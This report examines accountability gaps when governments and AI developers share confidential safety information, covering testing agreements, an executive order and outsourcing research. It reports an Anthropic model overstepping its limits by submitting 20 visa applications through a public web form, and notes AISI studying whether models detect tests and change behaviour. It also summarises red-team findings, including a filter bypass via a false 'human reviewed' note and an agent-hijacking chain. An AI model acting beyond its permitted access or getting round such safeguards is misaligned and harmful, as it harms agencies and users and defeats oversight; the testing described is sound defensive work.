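# Accountability gaps when governments and AI developers share sensitive safety information

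## What safety information do governments and AI developers share, and who should answer for it?

Since 2023 a handful of governments have tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before their public release. The developers that train these models, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, have given officials a growing amount of information about how the models behave, how they fail and how people misuse them. Most of this exchange is voluntary and much of it is confidential. Legislators, auditors, judges and voters see what governments or developers decide to publish.

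The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. The government responded with a state body to provide "publicly accountable evaluations". People still disagree about how far confidential testing can also be publicly accountable.

### The institutions

The body Britain founded is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026. It employs roughly 100 people, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, a Commerce Department unit, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration recently renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing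 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, handles signals intelligence and network defence. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

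Much of the current American system dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations cleared to use it before everyone else. Participation is voluntary, and under the order these provisions cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

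### Five flows of information

The exchanges fall into five flows, which differ in direction and in where the record ends up.

| Flow | What passes | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model access and test results | Developers let officials use a model; officials return their findings | The testing agency and the developer |
| Threat data | Both sides report software flaws, attacks and misuse | The agencies running the exchange and its members |
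| Incident reports | Developers tell an agency that a model has caused harm or come close | The developer, which has the logs, and the agency it told |
| Government intelligence | Agencies tell developers what they know about attackers or about a model's dangers | The originating agency, and the developer so far as it may keep a copy |
| Early-access decisions | Developers and officials settle who may use a model before release | The developer and any agency that took part |

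AISI's work on ChatGPT is an example of model access. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's red team, whose members simulate attacks on AI systems, bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team gives such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain agencies and companies. Developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their top models, so only the developer may know the reason for a test result.

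For threat data, the order directs the Treasury, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with volunteers from industry. Its members are to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they find and distribute patches. In July 2026 this was still largely a plan. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse. It also warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The order does not specify which agency keeps the clearinghouse's records, and the legal protections for threat data affect who else may read them.

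In the best-documented incident report, Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 non-immigrant visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said that the model had not compromised any agency systems. Anthropic's public account the next day confirmed several incidents but did not name the affected systems. The public learned of the State Department's involvement from a news article, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A White House task force then declared that all AI companies must report and remedy such incidents, but its statement did not specify a penalty for companies that fail to do so, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan,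 2026).

Intelligence that government shares with developers is the least publicly documented. Three days after the order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs several officials, among them the NSA's director acting through its AI Security Center, to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects that this could include sharing information and joint testing. The order also provides for agencies to share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". These documents set up ways to share information, but they contain no example of what an agency has shared.

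Early access to a model decides who gets protection first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. An organisation with such a model can look for its own weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools. Under the order, federal agencies can now help developers choose the trusted partners. The choice is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for making it and does not require anyone to explain a refusal.

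### What it means to be accountable

Nearly everyone favours accountability, but few people define it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

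Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough, but Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. Bad publicity or a forced resignation can count as a sanction, even without a legal penalty. The forum can also rely on others to help impose the sanction. An audit office, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but it can report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

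On this definition, transparency is not accountability, though it often makes accountability possible. A developer that publishes a safety report informs the public, but nobody in particular has the right to question the developer. Voluntary testing is harder to classify. Bovens accepts that an obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, so the lack of a legal duty does not rule out accountability. AISI can question a developer and judge its model. But it has no regulatory power, and its founders wrote that it would not be responsible for any release decision, so any consequences have to come from elsewhere.

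An agency that tests models is both a forum to which developers answer and an actor that answers to the legislature. Bovens describes ministers in much the same position, answering to parliament while civil servants answer to them. Confidentiality can strengthen the developer's accountability to the agency but weaken the agency's accountability to the legislature. A developer may tell CAISI more because CAISI will not repeat it, but CAISI then has less that it can tell Congress.

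ABC News reported that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the unit prominence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said the administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

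When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Executive Order 14409 raises this problem by assigning the design of the testing process to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the Commerce Department. The order is clearer about who designates a model, since the NSA's director decides after consulting the others.

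An accountability gap exists when a decision affects the public but no forum has the information, authority or means to hold the decision-maker to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* groups the elements of an accountability relationship into three steps (explanation, then questioning and judgement, then consequences), and a gap can occur at any of them. In the visa case, Anthropic gave the State Department an explanation within months of the events, but there was no stated consequence for a company that kept quiet. CAISI's unpublished reports leave a gap at the first step, because Congress can summon officials and cut budgets but lacks the findings it needs to decide whether to do so.

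Six mechanisms might close such gaps. Public-records laws let anyone request government documents, subject to exemptions, the legal grounds on which an agency may or must refuse. Legislative committees can question officials in public or behind closed doors. Auditors and inspectors can read files that outsiders never see. Courts can demand reasons for decisions and overturn them. Whistleblowers disclose information that their employers would rather keep secret. Journalists, customers and investors can damage a developer's reputation or take their money elsewhere, though they have no formal authority over it. Nearly all of these mechanisms depend on someone outside the exchange learning enough to start using them.

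### The case for confidentiality

Some of this information ought to stay secret, for reasons that differ from case to case.

Publicly describing an unpatched software flaw helps attackers immediately, but it helps defenders only after engineers have written and installed a patch. AI makes that interval more dangerous. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. There is therefore a strong argument for keeping the flaw secret, but only until the patch is installed. After that, the public can safely learn what the flaw was, who knew about it and how long they took to act.

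Some safety information may have to stay secret permanently, because a method for making a weapon cannot be patched like a software flaw. The New York Times watched AISI staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced step-by-step instructions for making anthrax at home. The newspaper published neither the instructions nor the system's name. The tests can be as sensitive as the answers, because the right questions about a pathogen reveal what the government knows. The UK government originally gave this work to a state body partly on the ground that only governments have the secret knowledge it requires. Since the public cannot see this information, someone with clearance has to check the work on its behalf.

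A leak of trade secrets harms the company first. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers share details of a model's architecture, data and training with government alone. Developers would also share safety evaluations, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that report in return. The authors, three of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, concede that the categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model behave safely is both a safeguard that others should copy and a commercial advantage.

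*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, warns that developers might avoid running tests that could reveal risks if they don't trust the government with the results. This concern applies to all three cases. The paper suggests assurances about how officials would use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. The warning is informed by interviews with officials, researchers and company staff, but it remains a prediction about how companies would behave. It is strongest in a voluntary system, where a developer that dislikes the terms can leave.

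### Secret findings and secret rules

All of these arguments concern technical findings: the flaw, the recipe, and the training method. The case for confidentiality is weaker for information about the review itself. Governments have withheld the rules of a review and its outcome, and they could also withhold the fact that it took place.

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised its voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model are classified. The law firm Cooley's briefing *AI Executive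 Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. The comparison is inexact, because a published legal category can still rely on a confidential test.

Some of the rules may be worth keeping secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass, and AISI is studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Publishing a precise threshold might also reveal to an adversary which capabilities worry the NSA most. Neither risk applies to publishing the procedure, which an attacker could not use. The procedure covers who decides, by what general standard, within what time, and how a developer can object.

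The existence of a review can be commercially sensitive because it reveals that a product is on the way, but that reason no longer applies once the product is released. Publishing the outcome is riskier, because announcing that a model on sale has failed a cyber test may attract attackers to it. Yet AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, so a government can evidently publish a conclusion about a dangerous model without publishing the means to misuse it.

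These kinds of secrecy affect accountability differently. If only the finding is secret, a judge or legislator with clearance can still compare it with a known rule. If the rule is secret too, an outsider cannot tell a sound decision from an arbitrary one, and even the developer may struggle to challenge it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised that participating companies have little ability to challenge a designation when the record is classified and no standard is defined. If officials conceal the review itself, nobody outside knows there is a decision to ask about.

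## What does research on outsourcing and public-private partnerships predict?

Since the 1980s, many governments have paid companies to run prisons, build hospitals and find work for the unemployed, and scholars of law and public administration have studied who is held accountable when these arrangements go wrong. Their work suggests where accountability might fail in AI testing. But the two situations differ greatly, because an outsourcing government pays a company to do the state's work, while an agency that tests AI models does its own work on a company's product and usually needs the company's consent.

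### How contracts change control

*Contracting Out and Accountability* (Richard Mulgan, 1997) starts from the chain of command inside an Australian government department. Each official answers to a superior, up to the minister, and any superior can step in at any time and overrule the people below. Contracting out breaks that chain because the company owes only what the contract specifies. Nobody can write a contract that covers every possible problem, so a minister may have no immediate remedy for an unexpected failure if the company has kept to its terms.

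Australia's Industry Commission, a government advisory body, had argued the opposite, that a department can transfer responsibility for doing a job but remains accountable for whether it gets done. Mulgan accepted that ministers still have to answer to the public, but thought this meant less once they had given up the power to intervene. He also thought the loss of control was part of the attraction. Public servants avoid risks because their mistakes embarrass ministers, and contractors can be more efficient partly because they escape that pressure. A government that contracts out is therefore trading accountability for efficiency, which may or may not be worthwhile in a given case. The efficiency isn't guaranteed, since Hodge and Greve (2007), in *Public-private partnerships*, reviewed evaluations of long-term infrastructure contracts and found contradictory results.

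The US Constitution generally applies to governments and not to companies. Courts make an exception mainly when officials were substantially involved in the challenged act. Metzger (2003), in *Privatization as Delegation*, argues that this is close to backwards, because a company with wide discretion over who gets a public benefit escapes constitutional limits, while a closely supervised company may have to obey them even though people could challenge the government directly. This gives officials who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to supervise less.

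Metzger argues that judges should ask whether the government has given a company power to act on its behalf. If it has, the people affected need a way to enforce their constitutional rights, such as a complaints system in which officials review the company's decisions. If they have no way to do so, a court should strike down the delegation. The company need not become subject to the Constitution, so the government keeps some freedom to design the arrangement.

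Metzger's approach allows governments to delegate a great deal, but other legal scholars worry more about which functions the state hands over. In *Partners, Not Rivals* (2002), Martha Minow warned that private provision could weaken the public's commitment to social services, and proposed attaching conditions to public money. Paul Verkuil went further in *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), arguing that public officials must make important government decisions themselves and need enough capable staff of their own to avoid simply approving what contractors propose.

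Greve and Hodge (2011), in *Transparency in Public-Private Partnerships*, studied projects in which a government and a company share risks and costs for decades. They found no evidence that governments adopted such partnerships to hide things, but the contracts still lead to secrecy. Officials and companies negotiate them under commercial confidentiality, whereas a legislature debates a bill in public. A private consortium then runs the project and holds much of the information about it.

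Some partnerships lack even a contract. *Private-Public Intelligence Gathering in the War on Terror* (2008), by the law professor Jon Michaels, examines cooperation between US intelligence agencies and companies after the attacks of September 2001. Companies held customer data that the agencies wanted, and they could often share it under fewer legal restrictions than officials would have faced in collecting it. By asking informally, an agency could avoid the need for a warrant or a formal order. This also left Congress and the courts with little to review, and they often did not know the cooperation was taking place.

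These arguments yield five predictions that evidence from AI testing could support or undermine.

| Prediction | Evidence for it in AI testing | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility blurs | After a harmful release, the developer and the agency each point to the other | One of them accepts the blame and has the power to act |
| Commercial confidentiality spreads | Agencies withhold their own rules and decisions on commercial grounds | Agencies withhold only technical details that a competitor could use |
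| The state loses expertise | Officials stop being able to check what developers tell them | Agencies find problems that developers missed |
| The state comes to depend on its partner | Agencies soften terms or findings to keep their access | Agencies publish criticism and still receive the next model |
| Informal deals replace legal duties | Officials use unwritten requests where a law would demand a record or a procedure | Written, published agreements govern the exchange |

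### What happened in outsourced services

The evidence on blurred responsibility is mixed. In the 1990s, British ministers facing trouble in prisons and New Zealand ministers facing trouble in public hospitals said they were responsible for policy, not daily management. The public did not accept this for long. Mulgan (2005), in *Government Accountability for Outsourced Services*, concluded that voters blame governments for failed services whoever delivers them, and that ministers who blame a contractor take a political risk. His main case was the Job Network, the companies and charities that Australia paid to help people find work. Its contracts gave the responsible government department access to the providers' records. Unhappy job-seekers could complain to the department, and then to the national ombudsman about how the department had handled the complaint.

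Still, Mulgan found that even if a minister accepted blame for the Job Network, Parliament lacked the details it needed to ask good questions. The department did not publish its assessments of individual providers, and parliamentary committees could not see individual contracts or question the providers directly. The contractors had become more accountable to the department, but much of that gain did not extend outside government.

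Partnerships that leave a company to monitor itself have had worse results. Under Britain's Private Finance Initiative (PFI), companies financed, built and maintained public buildings in return for payments over several decades. *Examining the Effectiveness of Current Information Laws and Implementation Practices for Accountability* (Waugh and Hodkinson, 2021) describes how public authorities typically paid the project company to check its own compliance. In January 2016 nine tonnes of masonry fell from a PFI-built primary school in Edinburgh. Investigators then found similar structural problems at more than 80 PFI schools in Scotland, and an independent inquiry concluded that self-monitoring had helped keep the problems from being detected earlier.

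The most striking case of commercial secrecy that Greve and Hodge describe is Melbourne's CityLink, a 22-kilometre toll road that cost about A$2.1 billion. The state's freedom-of-information law did not apply to the project, and the public could not at first see the forecasts of its benefits. The exact terms came out only after voters had removed the government that signed them and its successor had ordered an inquiry. Lawyers who reviewed the documents found that the company could choose among payment options that changed what it owed the state by a factor of four, but they still could not say clearly what the state had agreed to. Denmark built a new national archive under a similar partnership with a three-month public consultation and no scandal, so such partnerships do not automatically lead to secrecy on CityLink's scale.

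In Britain, the public's right to see a document can depend on who holds it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces freedom-of-information law. *The Information Commissioner's written evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2018) explains that the public can request information held by a contractor if the contract makes clear that the contractor holds it for a public authority. If the contract is silent, the public probably can't request it. The ICO's report to Parliament the next year, *Outsourcing Oversight* (2019), called for the law to cover more organisations that perform public functions. One of its examples was a set of fire-safety surveys that Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed, had made for an NHS hospital trust. According to PublicTechnology's *ICO calls for outsourcers to adhere to FOI rules* (2019), the public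 had no right to see the surveys because Carillion held them and the trust did not. The CBI, a business lobby, replied that putting contractors under the law would deter smaller firms from bidding and make it less clear who was accountable.

In the largest test of these rules, Waugh and Hodkinson sent 687 freedom-of-information requests in 2016 and 2017 to public authorities with PFI contracts, covering about 95% of the contracts and authorities in the country. They asked where the buildings were, what penalties contractors had paid, how safety was checked and who had advised the authority. Fifteen per cent of the requests got no reply. Of the 586 replies, 28% provided everything requested, 40% provided some of it and 32% provided nothing.

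By far the most common reason authorities gave for not answering was that it would cost too much, and the researchers judged that 83% of the authorities using this reason had failed to justify their estimates. One council put the cost of a reply at £37,000. Legal exemptions of every kind, including commercial confidentiality, made up only a quarter of the 345 reasons. A legal right to information does little if the office that handles requests is understaffed or unwilling. However, Waugh and Hodkinson did not send similar questions about services that authorities ran themselves, so the results cannot show how much outsourcing contributed to the lack of answers.

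Pressure from legislators and auditors can also reduce commercial secrecy. A Parliament of Australia committee reported that governments were marking more and more contract material as commercially confidential, and that this weakened parliamentary accountability. Pat Barrett, the country's auditor-general from 1995 to 2005, urged agencies to write audit rights into their contracts, according to The Canberra Times' *Public servants still needlessly secretive about contracts*. In 2005, Mulgan wrote that the general presumption now favoured disclosure, though companies' own spending and pay remained private.

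There is less evidence that outsourcing drains expertise from the state. None of these researchers measured what officials knew before and after a contract, though they do show governments lacking knowledge they needed. The Danish government hired outside consultants for the financial side of its archive, and Greve and Hodge cite British research finding that politicians often could not understand the financial consequences of PFI deals. Waugh and Hodkinson add that a small pool of legal and accounting firms advised both sides. On one London housing estate, the group that had advised the private consortium also audited both the project company and the council.

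Dependence is easier to document because it can be seen in the contracts. CityLink's operator received a 34-year concession that could be extended to 54 years if profits were lower than expected. The Job Network department could end a provider's contract with fourteen days' notice and had other providers available. Dependence therefore varies with the length of the contract and the number of alternatives. Metzger similarly lists competing providers among the safeguards against abuse, because they prevent any single company from controlling the people who need the service.

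Evidence on informal deals comes mostly from arrangements that leaked, so nobody can say how common they are. *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism* traces how cooperation between intelligence agencies and companies, which existed before 2001, grew in the following decade. A law blog post, JB (2006), *The Public Private "Handshake" and the National Surveillance State*, called the practice important but relatively little noticed. The ICO has proposed a legal duty on officials across government to record significant decisions, which would partly address the problem. The duty would not open those records to the public, but it would give an auditor or judge something to examine.

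### Where AI testing differs

All of this research examines what happens when a company does something the state used to do, or would otherwise do. Developers built and tested frontier models themselves, without any such transfer, and governments began checking the models later. Delegated aircraft certification, in which a manufacturer's own employees perform checks for the regulator, is much closer to outsourcing.

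How one judges these arrangements depends partly on what came before them. Mulgan could compare a contractor with a government department overseen by a minister, an ombudsman and an auditor, and count what the public had lost. Before AISI and CAISI existed, the public had no comparable control over how a developer tested its models. A confidential government test may therefore be a poor substitute for a public one and still be better than no outside test.

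Responsibility will probably be less clear in AI testing than it was in outsourcing. Voters blamed ministers for bad hospitals because they saw hospitals as the government's job, but they have no settled view about whose job it is to keep a dangerous model off the market. A developer could defend a harmful release by pointing out that AISI, a government institute, had tested the model, and AISI could correctly reply that it never takes responsibility for release decisions. The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted don't test this prediction, because the State Department only received them and had not examined the model.

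Commercial confidentiality is also a problem in AI testing, but it works differently. The law did not cover Carillion's surveys because a company held them. When CAISI or AISI tests a model, the agency writes and keeps the findings, so there is a government record from the start, though the agency may withhold it under an exemption or classify it. The developer keeps its own logs, training methods and internal tests, much as a contractor keeps its files.

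Outsourcing also creates public records that voluntary testing may not. Australian agencies had to tell Parliament the supplier, subject, price and duration of every contract above A$100,000, even when the rest of the contract was secret. Such rules apply to public spending, so if a developer gives an agency free access to a model, there may be no purchase to report and no price for an auditor to question.

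Governments had little experience of testing frontier models to begin with, and Britain at least has been gaining it through AISI's red team, so the prediction that the state will lose expertise does not fit. AISI still lacks developers' knowledge of how they trained their models, and more staff would not solve that. The prediction could still come true in the United States if CAISI, on its much smaller budget, came to rely on developers' own test results. The government would then be asking companies to certify themselves, as British authorities did with their schools.

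Of the predictions in this research, dependence fits AI testing best, at least in how the arrangement is structured. A government can replace a cleaning company it dislikes, but an agency that wants to examine Anthropic's Mythos before release can get it only from Anthropic, which can decline under a voluntary scheme. The agency has no fee to withhold or contract to cancel. Its position improves once the model is on sale, because anyone can then test the public version, but by then it is too late to fix problems before release. Dependence may or may not also change what agencies say. AISI quickly published its findings on Mythos, which suggests that a dependent agency need not keep quiet, though one case cannot show what an agency leaves out.

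Michaels's argument about informal deals applies only in part. The intelligence agencies he studied used such deals to get around existing legal procedures. Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to submit their models, so a developer that informally agrees to a test is not helping officials avoid a duty to test. The order is also a public document that names the official who designates a covered frontier model, which makes it more formal than an unwritten agreement. The unpublished testing framework and the reported request that CAISI's staff brief the White House informally look more like what Michaels described. Even when an unwritten report is lawful, it can leave a congressional committee with no document to request.

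Metzger's point about incentives also applies here, although her legal category fits badly. A developer that decides who may use its own unreleased model appears to be exercising its rights as an owner, not government power. But under the order, federal agencies may help developers select trusted partners. If officials suggest names and the developer makes the formal choice, a hospital or bank that does not get access will struggle to show that the government decided anything. Officials would be easier to challenge if they were more closely and openly involved, so they have a reason to keep their role advisory.

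### Can a partnership make a company more public?

Jody Freeman, an American administrative lawyer, was more hopeful about the same mixing of public and private work. In *The Private Role in Public Governance* (2000), she described governing as a set of relationships in which public and private actors negotiate how to make, carry out and enforce policy. If companies already take part in all of this, law that focuses only on officials misses much of what needs oversight.

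In her later chapter, *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (2006), Freeman argues that privatisation can extend public accountability, contrary to the usual complaint that it weakens it. Companies want profitable government work, so a government can require them to accept public goals as a condition of getting it. It can then hold firms to norms such as fairness and due process that they would otherwise have no obligation to follow. Freeman calls this "publicization".

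The Job Network offers some support. Providers had to follow a code of conduct based on public-service values, set up a complaints process and open their records to the department. But these public norms governed how providers treated their clients much more than how they hired their staff. In 2000, religious charities that had won large contracts asked job applicants about their beliefs, and the relevant minister defended them. Australia's human rights commission later said that religious tests were generally discriminatory but allowed exceptions, and it gave no extra weight to the jobs being taxpayer-funded.

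Freeman's argument applies best to AI when the government is a customer. An agency that buys a developer's models can refuse to pay unless the developer accepts outside tests or reports incidents. A testing institute has no comparable reward to offer. It can provide expert help, classified knowledge about threats and perhaps some public credibility, which a developer may value, but it also has to ask the developer for access. Bargaining can then lead the institute to adopt the developer's confidentiality habits, instead of leading the developer to adopt public norms.

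Yet voluntary testing has given the state access it could not otherwise have had. AISI examined Mythos without having the power to demand it, and OpenAI reports to the institute on its attempts to fix the weaknesses that the red team finds. This is a real form of accountability to a public body, and a stricter demand for openness might have discouraged it. It has the same limit that Mulgan found in the Job Network, because only AISI, the company and anyone they choose to tell can see whether the fixes worked.

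## What do governments give up in return for access to unreleased models?

AISI and CAISI depend on agreements with developers that determine what their testers see and may limit what they can disclose. Governments have learned a great deal from this access. In return, they have let developers choose which models to submit and when to release them, and have accepted at least some confidentiality obligations.

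### The agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to share models before and after release with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced that the unit would work with the UK's AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full agreement was not public. The press release listed no consequences for a company that disregarded a test result and did not define which results would call for action.

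CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before release, assessment afterwards and work in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, so a developer's information can reach people outside CAISI. The announcement includes none of the agreements' text and leaves open whether a developer can veto a publication, how long CAISI must keep information confidential, and whether a developer must give notice before withdrawing.

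Britain's arrangements are also voluntary, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) noted. Leading developers pledged access in 2023, and by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had provided it. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but Haven could not establish whether it had shared any beforehand. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) extensive access. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls this "voluntary collaboration" and does not set out the terms of the work.

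### How a voluntary test works

A test runs from the agreement to publication, though the two sides often repeat the middle steps several times.

| Step | Who controls the information | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both sides know the terms; the public gets a summary | Either side can decline to sign |
| Access | The developer chooses the model version, tools and documents | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |
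| Testing | The agency knows its methods and results; the developer knows how it built the model | Either side |
| Findings returned | The agency decides what to report, within its secrecy rules | The agency, for example if a finding is classified |
| Fixes | The developer knows what it changed; the agency knows only what it is told or retests | The developer |
| Release | The developer knows its own reasons and sets the date | The developer; the testing agency can only advise |
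| Publication | Each side writes its own account | The agency or its government, and the developer if the agreement allows |

Developers can give testers far more access than ordinary customers get. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. For this work, OpenAI provided prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testing could continue.

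This access helped AISI find flaws that most attackers would have missed. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met roughly weekly while OpenAI made changes and AISI attacked the new version. By the end, finding a single technique that defeated all the safeguards took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

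CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows what an outside team can add. CAISI had early access and kept attacking the product after release. It found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

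Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that government testers found in the company's classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get harmful answers from a model. The testers could get material past the filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that technique.

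These are substantial benefits, but the public learned the details from the companies. AISI's short statement, published the same day, referred readers to the two company accounts, as did a later one from NIST. The agencies' endorsement makes the accounts more credible than ordinary publicity, but the developers decided which government findings to describe, and readers cannot tell whether the testers found other flaws that the companies left unfixed.

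*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a wider survey published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and other evaluators. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response that it linked to the finding. Outsiders can therefore seldom confirm that a warning led to a fix. Companies may still fix flaws quietly or without crediting whoever found them, so 86% is not the share of warnings they ignored. The figure also includes findings from evaluators who had no special access and no agreement with the developer.

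### The executive order and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 added a second route to pre-release testing, run mainly by security agencies. A developer that is still building a model can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the order provides for a voluntary 30-day access period and the joint choice of trusted partners.

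Besides disclaiming mandatory licensing, the government accepts requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure when it accesses the model. The order does not require anyone to publish results. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer cannot rely on the order itself to challenge a designation.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the White House order the day after the president signed it. Michelle Nie noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which some in the industry thought too long. James Sanders called the classified benchmarking process unusual, because evaluators often keep test questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results. Sanders also pointed out that because the access period is tied to an external release, a developer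 can use a powerful model internally for months without offering it for review, and that the order may even encourage this.

Daniel Remler, also at CNAS, did not understand why the order had not made CAISI at least a joint leader of the process, given its experience. The order provides for consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST's director but never names CAISI. Developers must therefore deal with two groups of officials, and CAISI, the older group, which had been publishing some of its work, has the weaker position.

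In August 2026 the White House presented the unpublished framework for carrying out the order to leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to it. Public accounts of the framework rely on leaks and unnamed sources, and some details may be wrong or out of date.

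By these accounts, the framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it did not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers are to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. A mixed group of officials then reviews it for up to 30 days in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it. Those limits would hinder a company that relies on its newest model for research. They would also partly address Sanders's concern about internal use, but only for models the developer chose to submit and only during the review.

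Smaller developers complain about who attended the briefing, which Nolan's source said included only a handful of companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework, and companies that make them are unsure whether they could submit one. Some of these companies fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to carry government approval. Others have noted that exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Neither group can check its position without the framework's text, while the largest developers have seen the rules and can plan their releases around them.

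The public is in an even worse position. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that outsiders cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good because the government publishes neither the framework nor its evaluations. They also cannot see which companies helped to shape the rules. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued for the text. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the 132 pages the nonprofit had received by September were almost entirely redacted. The government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

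The nondisclosure terms that the order offers developers cover access to their models, not the government's own definitions and procedures.

### Why CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026, about a week after the president signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the administration carried out the order, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

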